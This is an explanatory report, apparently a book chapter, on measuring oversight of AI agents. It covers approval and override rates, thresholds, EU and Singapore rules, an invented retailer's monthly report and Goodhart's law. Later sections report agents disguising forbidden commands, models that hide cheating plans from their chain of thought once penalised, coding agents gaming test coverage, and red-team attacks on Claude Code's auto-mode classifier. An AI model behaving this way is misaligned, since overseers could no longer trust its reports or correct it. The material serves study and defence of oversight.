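Anthropic reported in March 2026, in its account of how it built auto mode, that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default, it reported 97%. The rejection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%.

Claude Code has so many users that chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the two figures, but they may not count the same thing. Anthropic doesn't give the period or the number of prompts behind either figure, and the set of prompts was changing. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. If that pace held from March to August, roughly a fifth of these users wrote their first such rule between the two figures. Others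 switched to auto mode or turned the prompts off.

Removing routine prompts lowers the approval rate, as at the invented retailer, but removing doubtful ones raises it. If users reject 70 of 1,000 prompts, the approval rate is 93%. If broad rules removed 400 of those prompts, including 50 that users would have rejected, users would reject 20 of the remaining 600, and the rate would rise to 97%. Many of the rules were broad enough to have this effect, so the whole change could have happened without any user becoming less careful or the agent improving.

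If the prompts were comparable, the figures would still fit two opposite accounts. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 prompts that reproduce both rejection rates:

| | March | August, if the agent improved | August, if reviewers grew careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 57 | 11 | 57 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Requests rejected | 70 | 30 | 30 |
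| Bad requests approved | 6 | 1 | 46 |

Two kinds of data would distinguish these accounts. A planted test in both months would measure the catch rate directly, but Anthropic has published only one such test, so outsiders can't tell whether its testers' 13.6% was better or worse than in March. An audit of a random sample of requests from each month would measure the share of bad ones. It would also help to follow the same users and kinds of command across both dates, and to compare session lengths, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session and longer sessions alone could therefore lower the rejection rate.

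Approval rates from before and after 14 August can't be compared directly, because from that date new sessions on several plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise. Most prompts after that date come from people who prefer manual approval, from business customers who hadn't switched, or from sessions in which auto mode handed decisions back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in total. Users may well reject more of the prompts in that last group, because they follow actions that auto mode had blocked. If Anthropic published an approval rate of 92% for the autumn, it wouldn't show that users had become more careful.

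### The longest runs

Anthropic also tracks how long Claude Code works before it stops, which indicates how much users let it do alone. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined slightly from mid-January. A safety team might interpret the decline as users taking back control.

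Anthropic suggests two more ordinary explanations. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work tasks. The arithmetic supports the first explanation. Suppose that one in a thousand of the established users' turns lasts more than 45 minutes, and that newcomers double the number of turns but add almost none that long. Only about one turn in two thousand now exceeds 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile of turn length falls, even though established users let the agent run as long as before. The median would barely move if the newcomers' typical turns were similar.

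New users can also shift override rates, because they interrupt 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. If each group made half of the turns, the overall rate would be 7%. If more new users then joined and doubled the total number of turns, the rate would fall to 6%, even if nobody changed how they supervise.

Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, interprets the same chart as showing a dip when the user base jumped, then a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. That interpretation would fit poorly with Anthropic's argument that the earlier rise was smooth across model releases and so wasn't due only to better models. But Anthropic published the chart on 18 February and released the model that same month, so the chart includes less than three weeks of data after the release. A chart restricted to people who joined before January would help to settle whether new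 users caused the dip and whether the new model caused the rebound, as would the number of very long turns per established user.

### Reading the measures together

Most changes in a single measure have at least two possible explanations, and a second measure often supports one of them. The table lists common combinations and assumes that nobody is deliberately distorting the figures.

| What moved | Likely explanations | Next check |
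|---|---|---|
| Violations up, detection time down | The monitor finds more, or the agents are behaving worse and failures are more obvious | Run the old monitor on the new month |
| Violations down, detection time up | The monitor has lost coverage, or only the hard cases remain | Compare the logs with an independent record, then plant violations for the monitor |
| Overrides down, planted-test catches down | Reviewers are less careful or overloaded | Requests and minutes per reviewer; audit the approvals |
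| Overrides down, planted-test catches steady | The agents propose fewer bad actions, or fewer doubtful requests reach reviewers | Count the actions that skipped approval |
| Overrides up, planted-test catches steady | The agents' proposals are worse, or a rule has become unclear | Sort the rejections by reason and by model version |
| Blocked violations up, executed violations steady | The agents are testing their limits more, or a new control blocks legitimate work | Read the blocked attempts |
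| Violations down, exceptions up | People are lifting controls for actions that used to count as violations | Review who granted the exceptions and why |
| Violations steady, customer complaints up | The agents cause harm that no rule covers | Compare the complaints with the written boundary |

The combinations are meaningful only if the movements in them are not due to chance. Six measures charted monthly give 72 points a year. With limits that chance crosses about 0.3% of the time, there is roughly a one in five chance of at least one false signal in a year. If the firm instead investigated every point as unusual as the month with 8 severe violations, it would investigate three or four false signals a year, and with enough of them, some would match a pattern in the table.

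The invented retailer could use the table if its rejection rate fell from 3% to 1.5% over four months while its reviewers went from catching 30 of 50 planted requests to catching 15 of 50. Chance can't easily explain a drop that large in catches, so the reviewers are the likely reason for the lower rejection rate. Suppose the firm then finds that each supervisor is handling twice as many requests a day because two colleagues have left. Retraining the remaining supervisors would do little about their workload, but sending them fewer requests might help.

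## Setting thresholds and reporting the results

If reviewers start catching 15 of 50 planted requests instead of 30, somebody has to decide whether the agents may carry on as before. That decision is easier to make and defend if the organisation wrote down beforehand which results would lead it to widen an agent's freedom, narrow that freedom or stop the agent. For the invented retailer, widening might mean raising the £100 refund limit to £200, narrowing might mean sending every refund to a supervisor, and stopping would mean suspending the refund agent's account.

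Under Mavračić's proposal, a firm registers each Policy Card before the agent goes live. The registry keeps the card's version, a checksum that reveals later edits, the targets and any approved exceptions. Any change to the card creates a new version, which needs fresh approval. A manager can still loosen a limit after a bad month, but the registry will record the change.

### Fixed limits, bands and automatic stops

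A fixed limit suits a measure for which one direction is always better. Mavračić's card for a payments agent sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that break the policy, measured over 30 days, and a target for staff to handle 95% of escalations within an agreed time. The card for the clinic sets a target median of 15 minutes for a clinician to take over and review a case, and a target for clinicians to judge 90% of escalations warranted.

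A firm needs a minimum amount of evidence to judge whether an agent meets a fixed limit. An agent that made 50 payments in 30 days without a violation would appear to meet the 1% target, but an agent that broke the policy in 3% of its payments would have a 22% chance of the same clean record. By the rule of three, the firm needs about 300 clean payments before it can be fairly confident that the true violation rate is below 1%.

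The retailer can therefore compare its limit with the range of plausible rates. Suppose it audits 400 of the refund agent's payments against a 1% limit:

| Violations found in 400 audited refunds | Plausible true rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 0.75% | Widen |
| 5 (1.25%) | 0.4% to 2.9% | Leave unchanged and audit more |
| 12 (3%) | 1.6% to 5.2% | Narrow |

With five violations, the measured rate is above the limit, but chance could explain the excess. A firm that worries more about harm than about lost work could restrict the agent anyway, since it can undo that decision more easily than a wrongful payment. The agent would then do less legitimate work. Tallam proposes measuring this loss with a false-deny rate, the share of actions that the controls blocked although a correct policy would have allowed them.

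Escalation rates need both a lower and an upper limit. Tallam explains that too few escalations let consequential actions go ahead without review, while too many exhaust the people who answer them. Tallam gives no numbers for these limits because the best rate depends on the policy and the threats.

A firm can work out its own band for the escalation rate. The careful review of the retailer's 4,500 monthly tasks found that 150 needed a person, so an escalation rate below 3.3% would mean the agents were missing some. If supervisors have time to answer 300 escalations a month properly, the upper limit is 6.7%. A rate outside the band is a good reason to investigate. The retailer's actual rate of 5% is well inside it, although its agents failed to escalate 60 of the 150 tasks, so being inside the band is only weak evidence that agents escalate the right tasks.

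An agent can stay within a limit or band and still cause a disaster with a single action. If a payments agent made 10,000 payments and sent one to a party under sanctions, its violation rate would be 0.01%, far below the 1% target. Mavračić's format therefore requires every card to list at least one critical event that counts as a failure regardless of the averages. For the clinic, these events include issuing a diagnosis and assessing a patient without having their vital signs.

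Mavračić has these events trigger an immediate review or a plan for backing out, without requiring the agent to halt. A firm can also suspend the agent automatically, but only if the trigger rarely fires by mistake. The retailer's monitor flagged 560 actions in a month, 400 of them acceptable. If every flag stopped an agent, there would be about 19 stops a day, 13 of them unnecessary. A better trigger is something software can check with certainty, such as a refund going to an account that doesn't belong to the customer.

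Automatic responses can also be less drastic. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, hands decisions back to the user after repeated blocks. Changing an agent's permissions automatically may be harder in a large institution. Pan writes in The Business Times that when a senior banker was asked whether a bank could adjust an agent's powers immediately as circumstances changed, the banker called the question difficult and said it needed more analysis.

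An automatic stop also needs regular testing, because a month without stops looks the same whether nothing went wrong or the trigger is broken. The retailer could make one forbidden refund a month in a test account and check that the agent's access ends.

### Where vendor benchmarks come from

Many firms would rather use a published threshold than work out their own. *How to measure agent performance*, an article by DataRobot, which sells software for running agents, recommends a score of at least 95% for task adherence and 85% for goal accuracy. Task adherence measures whether agents follow the prescribed workflow, and goal accuracy is the share of attempts that achieve the intended outcome. It also recommends that customer-facing agents give false or invented answers less than 2% of the time.

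DataRobot cites no study, sample or customer data for any of these numbers. It also doesn't define the 95% well enough for anyone to test it. The score covers workflow compliance, unauthorised actions and breaches of scope, but DataRobot doesn't say how to combine them or what unit to count.

The missing unit makes a large difference. If the retailer applied the 95% to actions, it would accept 5,000 violations in 100,000 actions, 25 times as many as its agents commit. If each action has an independent 5% chance of breaking a rule, an agent that takes 20 actions per task will commit a violation in about 64% of its tasks. If the 95% applied to tasks instead, only one task in 20 could contain a violation. Severity matters as well, because 95% compliance is good for a rule about greeting customers by name but a serious problem for a rule about paying the right customer.

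DataRobot's advice on process is more useful than its numbers. It recommends auditing samples by hand weekly instead of quarterly, basing alerts on business impact as well as statistical deviation, and temporarily isolating an agent that mishandles personal data.

The targets in the Policy Cards shouldn't be borrowed either, because Mavračić wrote them for example cards and didn't base them on results from a bank or clinic.

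A firm can derive a limit from the loss it is prepared to accept:

highest acceptable number of violations = acceptable monthly loss / average loss per violation

If the retailer can tolerate losing £7,500 a month and the average violation costs £25, its limit is 300 violations a month, or 300 per 100,000 actions at its current volume. This formula works for frequent, recoverable losses, but not for leaking a customer's address or deleting a database, which the retailer should handle with automatic stops.

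### What review costs

The estimate that Pan quotes comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. For an agent that handles a customer-service task in banking, McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of variable running costs (those that rise with each extra run) and payments for the AI model make up 20 to 25%. It presents these figures as typical of this kind of agent, not as measurements of one bank's system, and describes no sample or method. McKinsey also only expects that risk and functional experts would review 10 to 20% of runs in customer onboarding.

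Agents also have fixed costs. In another McKinsey example, a conversational agent that signs up 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises the cost to $15,000 to $20,000. At the midpoints, the second 2,500 customers add $5,000, or $2 each, so about $7,500 of the original cost is fixed. If human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable cost here too, it would be 28 to 30% of the total cost at 2,500 customers and 40 to 43% at 5,000.

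If people reviewed 10 to 20% of these runs, each review would cost between $7 and $15, or about 7 to 15 minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour. This rough calculation combines McKinsey's figures for different tasks, but it lets a firm compare the cost of review with the benefit.

A review pays for itself if:

share of bad requests × catch rate × average loss > cost of one review

Suppose each three-minute review costs the invented retailer £1, and 1% of requests are bad. Team A, which catches 90% of bad requests, is worth its cost if the average bad request would lose the firm more than £111, while Team B, which catches 10%, is worth its cost only if that loss is above £1,000. If the average loss is £250, reviewers have to catch at least 40% of bad requests to break even. The actual break-even point is somewhat higher, because reviewers also reject good requests and stop some bad ones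 that another control would have blocked.

The calculation supports reviewing fewer requests but choosing them more carefully. Pan suggests choosing them by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, so that a person reviews a large transfer to a new counterparty but not the assembling of documents. Tallam puts particular weight on reversibility. An agent that wrongly cancels a meeting can restore it, but a bank can't quietly take back a payment, so Tallam would require a person's approval before each transfer.

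McKinsey advises firms to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person, and expects oversight costs to fall in some workflows as agents become more reliable. A firm that follows this advice should measure its reviewers' catch rate before it removes them. If the rate is low, the firm loses little protection by moving them elsewhere, but it also had less protection than it thought.

### What laws and official guidance require

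Most official texts tell organisations to oversee and monitor AI systems but leave the choice of measures to them.

| Text | What it requires or advises | Specific measure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's lifetime | None |
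| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | Reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations should check that human oversight works | Human override rate |
| Guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore | Financial firms should apply controls in proportion to risk | None in Pan's account |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Organisations should govern, map, measure and manage risks | None in Mavračić's account |

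The EU rules apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes systems used for hiring or credit decisions and some safety components of regulated products. An agent that pays refunds probably falls outside this category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a compliance vendor's paraphrase, lists what overseers must be able to do, including remain aware of automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system.

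People can have these abilities without using them well. The retailer's reviewers could reject any request, yet they caught only 14% of the planted ones. A provider that wants evidence of effective oversight has to choose its own measure, and a catch rate from planted tests is the closest to the article's stated aim.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires monitoring after a product's release to be proportionate to the risks. Monitoring must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, include analysis of how it interacts with other AI systems. That analysis could matter for agents that call one another. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power to give providers more flexibility. It instead requires guidance with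 a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 73* contains the only hard numbers, which are deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its AI system caused it, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

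All three periods run from awareness, so they don't limit detection time. A provider that took 150 days to notice an incident could report it 15 days later and still be on time. The date of awareness can also be disputed. In the retailer's incident with the unread flag, a supervisor read the flag 47 hours after the monitor raised it. If a two-day limit applied and an authority counted from when the flag was raised, the firm would have had one hour left to report.

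Article 73 also affects how a firm stops an agent. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An automatic stop should therefore suspend the agent's access and preserve its logs, instructions and stored files. A quick fix can easily remove evidence, as when OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 erased the agents' first message board.

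Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the requirements for them, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and reporting, are in a different chapter, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* doesn't list among the exceptions to the general date of 2 August 2026. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives that date. On paper, providers already have to monitor and report, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't yet apply, so it is hard to see which systems these duties could cover before December 2027.

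Even after that, a system of a type that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date has no new obligations until its design changes significantly. McKinsey notes that firms often have to adjust working agents every couple of days, so providers will need to know which changes count as significant.

The European Commission's guidance on reporting was due by 2 August 2025, but it was not until 26 September that *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft for consultation. According to the law firm Freshfields, an organisation using an AI system takes on the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. That wait would use up half of a two-day reporting limit, so organisations that buy agents need a reporting procedure of their own. Another law firm, Latham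 & Watkins, reports that the draft proposes lighter duties for sectors that already have equivalent rules, such as critical infrastructure. Companies in those sectors would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights and report other incidents under their sector's rules.

Singapore's framework is more specific about human oversight because it names the override rate, but an organisation still has to work out what a low rate means. For banks, Pan describes a second document from the monetary authority, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, which gives more detailed guidance on authorising, recording and escalating agents' actions.

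Mavračić criticises the NIST framework, the EU Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for specifying which information must exist but not how to present it so that software can check it. This flexibility has some merit, because a single required violation rate would have the same problem as DataRobot's 95%. But it also lets two organisations follow the same text and publish figures that nobody can compare.

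### A monthly report

The invented retailer's report should fit on one page and show each result next to the rule the firm set in advance. The compliance rule works like the one for the audit of 400 refunds. The firm narrows its agents' freedom if the lowest plausible number of violations is above 300 per 100,000 actions, and considers widening that freedom if the highest plausible number is below 150. The reviewers' minimum catch rate is 40%, the break-even figure.

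The compliance estimate comes from the monitor's confirmed violations and the audit samples, and assumes that the auditor found no violations among the 1,000 low-risk actions. The detection times cover incidents that began in the latest quarter, because one month has too few incidents. The decisions in this report are based on the coverage figure, the planted requests, the detection times and the drills. The 99.8% compliance rate and 3% override rate wouldn't have led to any action on their own.

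| Measure | Result | Rule fixed in advance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10 of 11 agents; 100,000 of 125,000 actions (80%) | At least 95% of actions | Suspend the marketing agent until it has an owner, a written boundary and logs; widen no agent's freedom |
| Boundary compliance, logged actions | 99.8% (plausible range 99.5% to 99.8%); 160 confirmed violations, about 195 estimated, possibly as many as 500 | Narrow if the lowest plausible count is above 300; consider widening if the highest is below 150 | No change; audit more low-risk actions to reduce the uncertainty |
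| Boundary compliance, unlogged actions | Unknown | No unlogged actions from a known agent | Covered by the suspension |
| Override rate | 60 of 2,000 requests rejected (3%); another 40 corrected (2%) | No limit; read with the next row | None |
| Planted requests caught | 7 of 50 (14%; plausible range 7% to 26%) | At least 40% | Staff handle refunds above £100 themselves until reviewers pass a new test |
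| Escalation rate | 225 of 4,500 tasks (5%) | 3.3% to 6.7% | No change |
| Detection time, incidents found by the monitor | 7 incidents, median 1 day | Review any incident that lasted more than 14 days | None |
| Detection time, incidents found by staff | 3 incidents, median 6 days | Same | None |
| Detection time, incidents found by customers | 2 incidents, 20 and 30 days | Same | Review both; find out why the monitor missed them |
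| All incidents, provisional | 12 found so far; median 2 days, total 75 days | Revise after six months | None yet |
| Timed drills | 10 run; monitor flagged 8, people recognised 6 | People act on every flagged drill | Send flags to a named person on duty, who must read them within four hours |
| Automatic stops | None; the planted test refund stopped the agent | The monthly test must succeed | None |

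## When people or agents optimise for the measure

Under the rules in the invented retailer's report, a low catch rate takes work away from reviewers, and a high violation count restricts agents that other staff depend on. Everyone who contributes to the figures therefore has a reason to make them look better, and there are often easier ways to do that than governing the agents well. Agents can also distort the figures without intending to, because training that rewards a good figure rewards every way of reaching it.

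### Where the principle comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart made the best-known version of this observation at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Discussing money supply targets, he said that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a long-standing link between the amount of money and prices may fail once a central bank starts using the amount of money to control prices. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he later called his statement a throwaway remark.

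In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979; reprinted as Campbell, 2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more officials rely on a public statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it should monitor. In one of the paper's examples, police departments were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Officers left complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving them. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

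The most quoted wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her article on audits of British universities appeared in 1997 and went online as *Improving ratings* (2009).

Campbell's version is the most useful for agent governance because it separates damage to the measure from damage to the process being measured. Leaving violations out of a report makes the retailer's report wrong, but if supervisors try to improve a figure by no longer rejecting refunds, bad payments go out.

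### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The simplest is regressional. An imperfect measure equals the true goal plus noise, so picking the highest scorer also selects for luck. Suppose the retailer tries ten versions of its refund agent for 1,000 actions each and keeps the one with the fewest violations. If all ten break a rule in 0.2% of their actions, there is a 77% chance that at least one will finish its trial with no violations. The firm would adopt that version, which would then break a rule in 0.2% of its actions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, but a second trial of the winner would reveal it.

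In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among ordinary agents, fewer violations usually mean better judgement, but an agent with almost none may simply be refusing most of its tasks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on AI agents, argues that this failure is hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. In an example from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), coding agents that have to maximise test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, may write tests that run every line but check nothing.

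The causal variant occurs when someone raises the measure without changing whatever linked it to the goal. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised a defect spent longer on the task than those who missed it. If the retailer responded by disabling the "approve" button for ten minutes, review times would rise, but a supervisor who spent the ten minutes answering email would catch no more bad refunds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but a model that learns to write longer ones doesn't necessarily become more informative.

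The adversarial variant involves someone else with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. If the retailer paid staff £20 for each agent violation they reported, some might give the agents vague instructions to make violations more likely, then report the violations.

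These mechanisms do more damage when the measure can diverge further from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, or how likely very large gaps are. The proof uses an idealised model, but it suggests that a firm should be more careful with targets for an agent that can delete databases than for a refund agent with a £100 limit, because the limit caps the damage each refund can do while the compliance figure still looks good.

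### How each measure can improve while governance does not

The table shows six ways to improve the invented retailer's figures, assuming that the monitor finds every violation. It leaves out the forgotten marketing agent.

| What someone does | What the report shows | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the refund limit from £100 to £500 | Violations fall from 200 to 140 | The average refund rises; the old rules still give 200 violations |
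| Moves all high-risk work to an agent without logs | Violations fall from 200 to 90; compliance rises from 99.80% to 99.90% | Coverage falls from 100% to 90%; the payment provider lists refunds that no log contains |
| Discourages supervisors from rejecting requests | Rejections fall from 60 to 20 | Reviewers catch fewer planted requests; reversals and complaints rise later |
| Rejects harmless requests | Rejections rise from 60 to 100 | Reviewers catch no more planted requests; staff resubmit the same refunds |
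| Reclassifies the two slowest incidents as service errors | Total undetected time falls from 75 days to 25 | The firm compensates customers for events that have no incident record |
| Starts the clock when a supervisor recognises the incident | Detection time for the misdirected refunds falls from 49 hours to zero | The payment record shows wrong refunds from before the recorded start |

Some of these changes happen without intent to deceive. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. People who do this want to finish their work, but the compliance rate changes just as it would if they had set out to raise it. The traces can also have innocent causes, so each one is a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation.

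A trace is useful only if the people who produce the figure don't control the record containing the trace. Campbell notes that unrecorded complaints to the police were hard to check because nobody else kept a record of them. The retailer can check refunds against the payment provider's list, but an unlogged agent that reads customer files might leave no trace. Moving work out of sight is therefore the most dangerous of the six, because the other five distort the figures for work that the firm can still examine.

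The override rate is unusual because people can distort it in either direction. A manager who thinks that rejections mean a poor agent will want fewer of them, and one who has read that a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping will want more. If the retailer told Team B, whose reviewers caught only 2 of 20 bad requests, to reject at least 5% of requests, the team could comply by rejecting another 40 good ones. It would still catch only 2 bad requests, its precision would fall from 3.3% to 2%, and 40 more customers would have to wait. A target for the share of planted requests that reviewers catch would at least encourage them to look for bad requests.

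Police have reclassified crimes to improve their statistics. Campbell cites several studies which found that the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime rate, as police recorded fewer crimes and downgraded others to less serious categories. The retailer's team would be most tempted to downgrade incidents that took weeks to find, since removing them improves the detection time most. Requiring someone outside the team to approve each downgrade would help, as would publishing the number of downgrades next to the median.

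### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving car testing offers a long-running example of an intervention rate that became a score. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, companies that test these cars have had to report their disengagements every year since 2014. The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safe operation required it. The reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than 9 million test miles.

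Companies and journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and used the result to rank companies. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles and its safety drivers take over 100 times, or once every 1,000 miles. If its engineers replay each case and conclude that only 10 takeovers were necessary, the company can report one every 10,000 miles. The company could also improve the figure by testing on quiet roads. Worse, a driver who hesitates to take over improves the figure while putting other people at risk.

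Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) dates the state's new rules to 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably. The department says the old rule covered every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the old regulation's definition was narrower. Readers comparing two companies' figures therefore could not be sure that both had counted the same events.

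Some commenters on the draft had asked for the new measure, arguing that the old one led to burdensome reports of routine events. Companies still have discretion under the new measure, because somebody has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a failure or a precaution. The new rules compensate by requiring more kinds of data. Automotive Fleet lists hard braking, immobilised vehicles, miles travelled and a wider range of collisions. A company that labels a failure as a precaution may still have to report the hard braking that accompanied it. The department complained that the old figures were uninformative, but its explanation doesn't accuse any company of manipulating them.

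### Injury rates at Texas City

A measure can mislead even if nobody manipulates it. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In January 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had emphasised personal safety at its American refineries, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and had reduced its injury rates. BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence of good process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions.

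Preventing everyday injuries and preventing explosions require different precautions. Handrails and protective clothing reduce everyday injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid, which is how the disaster began. Because everyday injuries are much more common than explosions, they almost entirely determine the injury rate.

The retailer's compliance rate has the same weakness. If the firm halved its 200 monthly violations by writing clearer refund rules, compliance would rise to 99.9%, but the firm would know no more about whether an agent could delete its customer database. That depends on facts such as which agents have permission to delete records and whether the firm can restore its backups. The firm should check these directly and report them separately, even if the compliance rate improves.

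### Agents that learn to avoid the monitor

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law because the models it studied weren't capable of manipulating the measure, but it said later models might be. OpenAI's monitor has since detected an agent disguising a forbidden command, which suggests that some models now are.

Training can produce a similar result even if the model never plans to deceive anyone. Developers train models partly by scoring their behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score includes a penalty whenever a monitor flags an action, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses.

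Suppose a model takes 1,000 bad actions during training and the monitor flags 800 of them. The penalties make the flagged kinds rarer, while the other 200 go unpenalised. If the flagged kinds fall to 40 and the rest stay at 200, bad actions fall by 76% but flags fall by 95%, and the monitor's catch rate drops from 80% to 17%. More training on the same verdicts would do little to reduce the 200 unflagged actions, and could make them more common if they help the model finish its tasks.

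A firm that never trains a model can make the same mistake when it rewrites its agents' instructions. If the retailer revises them every week until the monitor raises fewer flags, it is choosing instructions that avoid flags, which may not be the ones that prevent violations. An audit sample would show whether violations had fallen as much as flags.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, needs particular protection because monitors use it to see what an agent is trying to do. In experiments OpenAI published in 2025, researchers penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing the plan down. OpenAI therefore keeps chains of thought from the automated graders that set the rewards in training, so that a model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look acceptable.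 The drawback is that a developer who finds a troubling plan in the reasoning can't simply train the model not to write such things.

Because models can also recognise some tests, a firm should compare test results with samples of real work.

### Remedies and what they cost

Pairing measures works best when distorting one makes the other worse. Campbell describes Soviet factories that made the heaviest nails when their target was total weight and the smallest when it was the number made. A factory that had to meet both targets couldn't have gone to either extreme. The retailer can pair the rejection rate with the share of planted requests that reviewers catch, and the compliance rate with coverage. Campbell expected several imperfect indicators to work better than one, but noted that Ridgeway doubted it. People can still meet two targets by neglecting work that neither covers, and each extra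 measure takes time to collect and read.

Unannounced audits prevent a team from preparing for inspection. Their main drawback is the labour they take. The retailer's audit of high-risk actions, for example, takes 67 hours whether or not it finds anything. Unannounced audits can also feel like a trap, so the firm should tell staff that it does them and how it uses the results, but not when they will happen.

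Someone independent of the team should do the measuring. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught disadvantaged children and earned more when the children's test scores rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. In a later study of the same kind, the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog. However, an outsider can know less about the work, and may count a large refund as a violation without knowing that a manager approved it by telephone. The team therefore needs a way to respond to the findings, but not to change them.

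Bonuses for a good figure encourage all the distortions in the table. Campbell observed that people in the Chicago area trusted census figures more than election results, although elections had far more safeguards against fraud. He thought this trust was justified, because votes determined jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. The retailer can't remove every consequence, because it has to use its figures to decide how much freedom the agents get, but it can keep those figures out of pay and appraisals. Campbell advised evaluators to judge programmes and not individuals, partly because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. The retailer would lose a way to reward careful reviewers, but it could still retrain those who miss many planted requests, as airports do with screeners.

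The last remedy is to test a control on cases its builder has never seen. In Apollo Research's test of Claude Code's auto mode, Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

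The result on the held-out set is the best evidence of a real improvement. The overall fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence because it also covers the attacks Anthropic had seen, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for each set. The figures also come from the company whose product was tested. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but gives no miss rates. Neither company says whether the stronger classifier also blocked more acceptable actions.

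A held-out set takes a lot of work to maintain. Once the tester explains which attacks succeeded, the builder can prepare for them, so the next test needs new ones. Apollo expects to repeat such tests periodically, for example when a developer releases a new version of a monitor.

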